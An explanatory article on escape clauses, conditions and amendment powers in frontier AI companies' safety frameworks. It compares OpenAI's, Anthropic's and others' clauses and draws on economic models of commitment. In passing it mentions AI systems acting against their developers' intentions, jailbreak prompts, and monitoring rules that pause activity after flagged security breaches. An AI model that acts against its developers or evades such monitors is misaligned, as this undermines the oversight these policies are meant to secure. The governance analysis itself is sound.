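# Escape clauses and exception conditions in voluntary AI safety pledges

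## What is an escape clause in an AI safety pledge?

An escape clause in an AI safety pledge is a term that releases a company from all or part of a safety promise when a stated event occurs. For example, a developer might promise not to sell a dangerous model, but add that the promise lapses once a competitor sells an equally dangerous one. The pledge itself is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct without being required to by contract or statute. An escape clause is also called an exception. The event that activates it is its trigger, and a company that relies on it is said to invoke it.

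Most of these pledges appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on testing their most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and on the safeguards they will apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an association of leading developers, describes severe risks in terms of harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The usual examples are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

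### How an if-then pledge works

The core of a framework is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". The dangerous level of ability in the "if" is called a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough that an attempt to make and release a catastrophic weapon would have a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

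If a model can do that, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model. In practice, this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

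So the company has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead anyway, and both are hard to judge. The ideal test of the threshold would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they built a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run that test. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as biology exam questions. A model that fails these is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous.

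### Why companies began to publish frameworks in 2023

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, originated the idea of responsible scaling policies and discussed it with developers during 2023. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It committed Anthropic to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety procedures. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later, set out the general case.

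Governments also pushed companies to publish safety policies. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, dated 27 October 2023, records that six companies published their policies at the Technology Secretary's request, days before an international summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework late that year. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of a joint declaration from May 2024, lists sixteen companies that committed to publishing their own frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

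The pledge appealed partly because people who disagreed about the danger could agree on it. METR pointed out that someone who wanted a moratorium and someone who thought it far too early to worry could both accept a rule that would take effect only if tests found dangerous abilities. Companies also had their own reasons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its first policy was meant to press the company's own staff to build safeguards in time. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that such policies would inform legislation.

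That last hope partly came true. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Having a framework is therefore no longer purely voluntary there, although each developer still describes its own approach to thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic addresses these laws partly through a separate compliance document, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a pledge in the sense used here.

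### Credibility

A pledge is credible if outsiders have good reason to expect the company to keep it when doing so requires a sacrifice. Keeping it at other times is very little evidence of this. For example, a company can easily keep a promise not to sell a product that nobody has managed to build yet.

If-then pledges require little of a company until the "if" comes true. Karnofsky presented this as an advantage in 2024, because sceptics could expect such a pledge to amount to little more than running tests. But it also means several years of compliance may be weak evidence of what a company will do once the condition is met.

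In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that might help people of modest skill and resources make chemical or biological weapons. In 2026 it judged that it had done so without undue burden, but warned that the same might not hold for higher levels of safeguards. It cited RAND's top security standard for model weights, which the research organisation itself had called "currently not possible". Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he saw no plausible way to reach the higher levels in the time available without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The 2025 episode is decent evidence that Anthropic would accept a moderate burden, but not much evidence about whether it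 would pause for years.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI was already revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new practices as work in progress.

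Karnofsky argues that the main purposes of these pledges never depended on ironclad promises. In his view, a company that has publicly tied a safeguard to safe development will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of lacking it. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) without its policy. He helped run the policy, so he is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on anyone believing that Anthropic would pause. It is less useful to a rival or government deciding whether to hold back in reliance on the pledge, because they need to know what the company will do when keeping the pledge would hurt it more than the embarrassment of breaking it.

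### Five ways to loosen the same promise

A hypothetical pledge with no qualifications might read, "We will not release a model that can walk a novice through making a biological weapon until outside testers have tried for thirty days, and failed, to get that help from it." A company can loosen this pledge in at least five ways, but only the first is strictly an escape clause.

| Device | Invented wording | What becomes of the duty |
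|---|---|---|
| Exception | "…unless a rival has already released an equally capable model without such testing." | The company must test until the rival's release, after which it may stop. |
| Condition | "Provided that every other leading developer does the same, we will not release…" | No duty arises until the others test too. |
| Scope limit | "This policy covers frontier models only." | The duty stays strict for the most advanced models and never reaches the rest. |
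| Vague standard | "We will not release such a model until our safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk." | The company still owes something, but thirty days of testing could become three. |
| Amendment power | "We may revise this policy as our understanding develops." | The duty holds in full until the company changes the text. |

The scope limit looks like the most harmless escape clause, and it often is, since a program that sorts photographs doesn't need a month of weapons testing. But its effect depends on how the pledge defines the systems it covers. The Seoul declaration applies only to frontier systems, which AGORA's copy defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". As the most advanced models improve, a model that met this definition last year may fall outside it this year while being just as dangerous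 as before. A developer that stays slightly behind the leaders can also argue that the declaration never covered it.

Vague standards are common in the frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum quotes several. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether its measures "effectively reduce" potential harms. There are legitimate reasons for such language, since the science of testing safeguards is young and a precise number might be wrong. But a vague standard lets a company do less without invoking an exception. To use an exception, a company must at least decide that the trigger has occurred, and outsiders can ask whether it did. Under "sufficiently minimize", a company could settle for three days of testing and never have to acknowledge that it departed from its pledge.

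The amendment power differs from the other four because a company can use it to add any of them later. Companies do use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, the ninth text in under three years. Many of the changes were small or added duties, but others weakened the policy. In May 2025, according to its public version log (Anthropic, 2026), the company narrowed the policy's scope by amending a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Procedural requirements can slow such changes. From the start, Anthropic required its board to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help govern the company. The Seoul signatories promised to explain publicly any change in their approach.

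### Exceptions, conditions and doubt

Exceptions and conditions are easy to confuse because they can be logically equivalent. "We will test unless a rival has released" and "we will test if no rival has released" call for testing in the same circumstances. They differ when the facts are uncertain. An exception leaves the duty in place until someone shows that the trigger has occurred, while a condition creates no duty until someone shows that the required fact holds.

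Suppose a company has finished a dangerous model, and unconfirmed reports suggest that a foreign competitor is already selling something similar without outside tests. Under the exception in the table, the company must keep testing, because a rumour does not prove that the exception applies. Under the condition, the company has to test only if someone shows that every other leading developer tests its models for thirty days. Developers keep much of their internal work private, so nobody may ever be able to show this, and the company could release its model tomorrow without breaking its pledge. Real frameworks contain both types of clause, and the wording does not always make clear which type a clause is.

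The same problem affects every if-then pledge, since a capability threshold is itself a condition. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial, partly because newer models had appeared by the time such studies finished. It chose to apply the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

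If a pledge had required safeguards only "if the model has this ability," a company unsure whether its model had the ability would not have had to act. Wording the condition as "unless we can show that the model lacks it" would have required safeguards as soon as the company was unsure. Karnofsky's 2024 essay recommends something close to the second wording, a buffer under which the duty begins when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Because doubt about models' abilities in biology has lasted so long, this choice of wording may well matter more than how high the threshold is set.

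### Too few exits, or too many

The standard argument for escape clauses, which METR made in 2023, is that if cautious developers stop and incautious ones continue, the pledge may give the lead to those least likely to use it well. METR therefore suggested a demanding exception. A developer could invoke it only if it believed that the risks from others' continued scaling were unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

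Karnofsky's essay of the following year, which uses the term "escape clauses", offers a much shorter version, in which the company may stop adhering if someone outside the system is close to building more capable models than its own. Both clauses address the same worry, but Karnofsky's doesn't require the company to admit danger or try another remedy. Several developers are usually close to one another, so this condition could be met much of the time. A pledge gives outsiders very little assurance if the company may drop it in most of the situations where keeping it would hurt.

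Removing escape clauses gives a company reason to promise less, or nothing, if it expects to be held to every word. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. A company may also drop or rewrite a pledge that becomes too painful to keep. Anthropic rewrote its pledge in February 2026, before reaching the levels it thought it could not meet alone. The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry.

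Critics of that rewrite had often understood the earlier policy as an unconditional promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that the text had always allowed for revision and had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to read the policy as unconditional, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

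## What exceptions do the pledges contain?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges both depend on their rivals' conduct, but in opposite ways. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones. Anthropic must delay its most capable models only if it has good evidence that its rivals are either well behind or careful.

### OpenAI's exception for a rival without safeguards

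OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new route, for example by helping an expert develop a novel and highly dangerous pathogen. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and for a Critical model it promises such safeguards during development as well.

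Section 4.3 contains the exception. Its heading is "Marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The trigger is that another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if:

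- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

If a rival released a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and its only safeguard was a filter that users could easily trick, OpenAI could relax its own biological safeguards but not its cybersecurity ones. It would have to announce the change and keep its biological safeguards stronger than the rival's filter.

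The confirmation requirement makes the exception hard to use, because OpenAI would need to know both what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. OpenAI can test a model that a rival sells, but it will rarely know enough about one that a rival keeps in-house. Even so, the clause covers development as well as release. OpenAI's summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, so anyone who read only the announcement would think the exception is narrower than it is.

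The clause has no end date. If the rival later repaired its safeguards, section 4.3 would not oblige OpenAI to restore its own. The public acknowledgement has no deadline either, so OpenAI could make it on the day it released the less protected model.

The minimum level of protection also depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, almost anything OpenAI does is "more protective". The condition about overall risk would then be nearly the only limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition.

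It is less clear how the exception applies to Critical models. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of these models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Section 4.3 lets OpenAI adjust the "level of safeguards" when a rival has a Critical system, but a halt is not obviously a level of safeguards. On a strict reading, OpenAI could use the exception to lower the standard after writing it, but not to avoid writing one.

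OpenAI is revising the framework, so this text may soon be replaced. In August, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new version would cover training and deployment together, but in September OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

### A quieter route in section 4.2

OpenAI considers its rivals under Section 4.2 as well as Section 4.3. Section 4.2 explains how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a planned release are sufficient. The group considers the model's capability, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the "baseline risk from other deployments". It estimates this baseline risk by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

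None of the conditions in section 4.3 applies to this step. For example, OpenAI's safeguards might stop most attempts to misuse a model, though the group would normally ask for more. If three rivals already sell similar models with weaker protection, the group could conclude that the remaining risk adds little and recommend release. Formally, OpenAI would not have adjusted its requirements, because it would have found that the model met them. It would therefore not have to announce an adjustment or show that it was more protective than those rivals.

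On a more charitable reading, Section 4.3 is meant as the only way to lower safeguards because of a rival, and the line in 4.2 is there only to give the group a full picture. The framework doesn't rule out the looser reading, though. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, including any decisive context, which might reveal that rivals' models had tipped the decision. But it may redact or summarise that disclosure to protect intellectual property or safety.

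Competitors have less influence on whether a model counts as dangerous in the first place. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so a model that gives a novice substantial new help beyond those tools counts as High even if competitors' models already offer the same help.

OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its deployment rule has no exception based on what rivals do. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

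Using the exception in section 4.3 would not free OpenAI from its legal framework. It is hard to judge how much protection this adds, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. Its sources for assessing risk include market analyses and lessons from other deployed models, so rivals' conduct could also affect its assessment.

### Anthropic's clauses from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had an exception for extreme emergencies. Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop it. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have been nearly enough to justify the exception.

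A footnote in the versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026 contained a broader exception. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

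That footnote resembles OpenAI's section 4.3 but, unlike that section, did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the careless developer. It also committed the company to lobbying for regulation, a duty OpenAI's clause does not contain.

The 2026 rewrite reversed this structure. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Appendix A of version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, instead sets out three scenarios in which rivals' conduct creates a duty.

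| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then owes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, with delays to development and deployment as needed | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
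| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Risk reduction that matches or exceeds theirs, with delays as needed | Anthropic compares itself with them as best it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |

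"Highly capable" here means that a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. The first two scenarios would not apply to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but met neither condition.

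### What remains when one close rival is careless

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to finish a highly capable model. One rival has excellent security and can make a strong argument that its model is safe. The other has done very little testing and stores its model where a competent thief could take it.

Anthropic is not in the lead, so it has no duty to delay under the first scenario. It has none under the second either, because that scenario requires strong evidence about all close competitors and one of them is careless. Only the general upleveling commitment still applies. If the careful rival has a cheap and effective monitoring system that Anthropic lacks, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but doesn't have to hold back its model in the meantime.

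Under Appendix A, a single careless rival close to the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to delay, even if ten other rivals are careful.

The same policy also commits Anthropic to a set of plans that do not depend on what rivals do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections. These include filters that block dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways past them, and security against theft. Anthropic may change the specifics, but any replacement must be at least as robust.

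This part of Anthropic's policy is stricter than OpenAI's. If a rival released an unprotected model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, OpenAI could invoke section 4.3 and weaken its own biological safeguards. Anthropic's policy has no matching exception for its existing protections. OpenAI's policy is stricter for more advanced models, because it still requires adequate safeguards unless the exception applies.

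Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how that comparison affected the decision, and describe any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

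The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it explicitly. This is a stronger check than anything in OpenAI's section 4.3, which names no special approver, but it sets no level of risk at which the approvers must refuse.

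An outside reviewer must also examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. It does not yet require them to finish before the board and the Trust decide, so their comments could come after Anthropic has gone ahead.

Another Anthropic rule works much like an exception. When a Risk Report describes the company's safeguards, Anthropic will either follow that description or track and report noteworthy departures, usually in a later report. It can therefore depart from a described practice and disclose this months later, though it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

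Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in situations Appendix A does not cover. The current version adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in those situations, but does not require it to.

### Where doubt falls

The two companies would often have to act on poor information about each other. Suppose both hear an unconfirmed report that a foreign developer has a model as capable as their own best models, with hardly any safeguards.

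OpenAI cannot use section 4.3 based on this report because OpenAI has not rigorously confirmed anything, so its safeguards stay in place. Section 4.2 is less clear, since the Safety Advisory Group may consider "any public evidence" about other companies' safeguards, and the framework doesn't specify how good that evidence must be. But section 4.2 covers only models that others have deployed, so a rumour about an unreleased one should not count.

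For Anthropic, the same report could remove a duty. If the company had been confident that it was alone in the lead, it would have had to delay until it could show that its model was safe. After the report, it may no longer have clear evidence that nobody else is close, and it does not have strong evidence that every close competitor is careful. The duty to delay applies only if it has one or the other.

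| What remains uncertain | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, Appendix A |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rival has an equally capable model | Safeguards stay | No duty to delay as the leader |
| Whether a close rival has good safeguards | Safeguards stay | No duty to match careful rivals |
| Whether the situation has changed back | No rule on restoring safeguards | The leader's duty ends when Anthropic stops believing in its lead |

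The last row of the table shows that the leader's duty could end easily, because it requires clear evidence to begin but only a change in Anthropic's belief to stop. A company under commercial pressure could sincerely come to doubt its own lead. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in the appendix, where it expects that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. This lets it resolve doubts in favour of caution, but also makes it hard for outsiders to show that it should have delayed.

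Both companies treat doubt more cautiously when it concerns their own models. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Its August 2026 monitoring rules have a similar default. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

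Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if the company finds it plausible that automation caused a doubling in the speed of progress, even without proof. The company can also act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing overall, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

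These cautious rules determine when a model counts as dangerous. Anthropic's obligations then depend on Appendix A, so the company could resolve every doubt about its own model in favour of safety and still have no duty to delay if it was unsure about a competitor.

### Shorter clauses at other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025. Companies revise these documents often, and the wording described here is from those editions.

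Google DeepMind's clause was the broadest. Its Frontier Safety Framework treated some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer used them. Google DeepMind added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The clause was closer to Anthropic's Appendix A than to OpenAI's section 4.3, but much less detailed. It did not specify how many other companies had to take part, so a single developer without similar protocols might have been enough for Google DeepMind to hold back. It also did not specify what evidence Google DeepMind needed or whether it would announce such a decision.

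Meta, Microsoft and Amazon judged a model's danger partly by what was already available, including from rivals. Meta's most serious category covered models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, and the company promised to stop development if it could not reduce that risk. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools and information, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model met Amazon's threshold for weapons if it gave material help beyond publicly available research and tools.

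Judging a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available is reasonable in principle, since a model that repeats a library book adds little. But this comparison can have the same effect as a competitor exception without anyone invoking one. If another company releases a model that gives dangerous advice, a second model with the same ability may no longer add much danger and may never reach the threshold. OpenAI avoids this, at least for biology, by comparing its models with the tools of 2021, a baseline that competitors' releases don't change.

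### Joint commitments and the promise to help a rival

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, contain no exception for what competitors do. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Taken literally, this requires a company to stop even if every rival continues. But each company sets its own thresholds and can take rivals into account when it does so. The commitments also let companies withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies.

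In a February 2025 progress report before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that it "remains committed" to its promises from the earlier summits. Two months later, it added section 4.3 to its framework. The two texts are compatible if the exception only allows changes that keep risk below OpenAI's threshold, but they conflict if it allows OpenAI to raise that threshold because a rival has already made the world more dangerous.

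OpenAI made an even firmer-sounding promise on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to this.

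The sentence has no exception for rivals and no measurable trigger. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies followed the rules, and what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI also argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers are not left behind, which makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI would observe any particular limit if others refused to.

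By contrast, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

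Unlike most competitor clauses, which let a company do less on safety when a rival is careless, the Charter committed OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival that was ahead. But OpenAI would be free to continue if it doubted either that the rival was ahead or that it was trustworthy, and a company might always have such doubts about a competitor.

### The clauses side by side

The table lists the main terms under which rivals' conduct or an emergency changes a company's obligations. "None stated" means the clause itself contains no such requirement, although other parts of the policy may still apply.

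| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What is released | Notice | Duration | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Some of the safeguards in that capability area | Public acknowledgement, with no deadline | None stated | More protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
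| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Rivals' deployments affect the baseline risk | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Possibly some safeguards that the group would otherwise want | General disclosures about major deployments | None stated | Safeguards must still sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | A substantial part of its restrictions | Consultation with governments | None stated | None stated |
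| Anthropic's 2024–25 footnote | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Anthropic | Some of the required safeguards | Acknowledgement of the overall risk, and a case to the US government for regulation | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, Appendix A, when in the lead | Anthropic lacks clear evidence of a lead, or stops believing in it | Anthropic; its board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The duty to delay a highly capable model | Risk Report, with redactions | As long as the lead is absent or unclear | Protections that do not depend on rivals |
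| Anthropic, Appendix A, when rivals are careful | Anthropic lacks strong evidence that every close rival is careful | As above | The duty to delay until it matches those rivals | As above | As long as the evidence is lacking | As above, plus an effort to match better safeguards that cost no more |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 clause | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | Potentially any of the framework's protocols | None stated | None stated | None stated |
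| OpenAI's 2018 Charter | A careful rival comes close to artificial general intelligence first | OpenAI | Nothing; the trigger creates a duty to stop competing and assist | None stated | Left to case-by-case agreements | Not applicable |

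## Why would a credible pledge contain any exception?

An exception can make a pledge more credible. Keeping a promise sometimes harms the people it is meant to protect. For example, a company might promise not to give outsiders access to its best model for finding software flaws, and hospitals might then need that model to stop a spreading cyberattack. A company may also abandon a pledge without exceptions, or never make it.

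Economists have studied the trade-off between commitment and flexibility mostly in central banking, saving, public budgets and trade. In their models, an exception helps only if something keeps the promiser from using it at will, such as a penalty for using it or an outside check.

### Overriding a rule at a cost

Workers and employers usually agree wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people, which tempts governments to create surprise inflation. Workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages, so inflation rises without the extra hiring. A strict zero-inflation rule removes the temptation, but it also stops the central bank from helping during a severe economic shock.

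*Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) describes a way to get much of the benefit of both credibility and flexibility, which the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and leaves that person alone in normal times. It can override the banker, but it suffers a penalty for doing so. In a mild downturn an override isn't worth the penalty, so the banker can ignore the government. In a deep recession it would be, and the banker, knowing this, supports the economy before the government steps in.

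Lohmann showed that appointing a strict central banker whom the government can override at a cost works better than appointing either a banker who shares society's preferences or a strict one whom nobody can override. But the government has to choose exactly how strict the banker is and how costly an override will be, which Mihov and Sibert consider implausible. The public must also believe that the government will intervene in extraordinary times and only then, and no law can define those times precisely. For example, the UK Treasury may give the Bank of England instructions for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim that an ordinary recession qualifies.

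Their own solution has no exception. They imagine a committee of "hawks", who always vote for zero inflation, and "doves", who would like to use surprise inflation to raise output. The public can't tell which is which, so a newly appointed dove may vote like a hawk to gain a reputation for toughness, which lowers expected inflation and makes a later surprise less damaging. When a shock is small, that reputation is worth more to the dove than an immediate response. When the shock is large, the dove is more likely to respond, so the committee behaves roughly as Lohmann wanted.

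A company could keep an unconditional pledge for years because a reputation for caution is valuable, then break it when the stakes became large enough. Until then, outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a company that would keep the pledge under any circumstances.

### A plain minimum when nobody can check

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who will learn later how much they need to spend, but who expects to be tempted to spend too much. The person can restrict their future choices in advance, in any way they like. The best restriction always includes a minimum level of savings, and the paper identifies the conditions under which that minimum is enough on its own.

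A person who commits to a minimum might allow an exception for genuine needs. But if only their future self knows whether a need is genuine, and claiming the exception carries no penalty, they can claim it whenever they are tempted, so the minimum no longer binds them.

In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), the economists Marina Halac and Pierre Yared apply the same reasoning to a head office and a division manager. The manager knows what a project needs but always wants more. In one of their illustrations, with the figures multiplied by 100 here, a project is equally likely to need any amount from 50 to 150, and the manager always wants 12 more than it needs.

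If the head office can't check, its best rule is to let the manager spend anything up to 138. Managers whose projects need more than 126 would like to spend more than 138, so the limit constrains them. These projects' needs range from 126 to 150 and average 138, so the limit is right for them on average. The rule still gives most projects the wrong amount. A project that needs 150 gets 12 too little, and one that needs 100 gets 12 too much.

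Under common assumptions about how needs vary, the head office would also do worse if it banned a middle range of spending but allowed some larger amounts. Some managers who wanted an amount in the banned range would spend the next allowed amount above it, and the extra overspending would outweigh any benefit. A pledge that allows only full safeguards or none has a similar flaw, because a company that needs slightly weaker safeguards has a reason to drop them all.

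Having to pay for flexibility can help even when nobody can check whether the flexibility is needed. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrected two of the 2006 results by showing that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a penalty that hurts the payer and benefits nobody. Someone who must burn money to spend more will do so only when the extra spending matters a lot to them.

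### Paying to use the exception

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models trade agreements with a penalty of this kind. Two identical countries repeatedly decide whether to keep their trade barriers low. Each gains by raising its barriers while the other keeps its own low, but both lose if both raise them. Domestic pressure for protection varies unpredictably, and neither country knows how much pressure the other faces.

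A country can comply, cheat, or invoke an escape clause at a price, which the model calls *k*. If it pays, the other country tolerates the higher barriers and they both return to the agreement in the next period. If it cheats, cooperation ends permanently. Its choice depends on how much it would gain from higher barriers now:

- If the gain is less than *k*, it complies.
- If the gain is greater than *k*, it invokes the clause, provided that *k* is no higher than a limit, *K*. At that price, paying to stay in the agreement is exactly as attractive as leaving it.
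- If the gain and the price are both above *K*, it leaves.

An AI company might face a similar choice. Suppose it gains 10 from suspending its safeguards for one period in normal times, and 60 in a real emergency. If it abandons the whole pledge, it loses trust worth 40.

| Price of invoking | In normal times | In an emergency | Effect on the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Invokes, and gains 5 | Invokes, and gains 55 | It never holds |
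| 25 | Complies | Invokes, and gains 35 | It holds except in emergencies |
| 50 | Complies | Abandons the pledge and gains 20, since invoking would gain only 10 | It ends at the first emergency |

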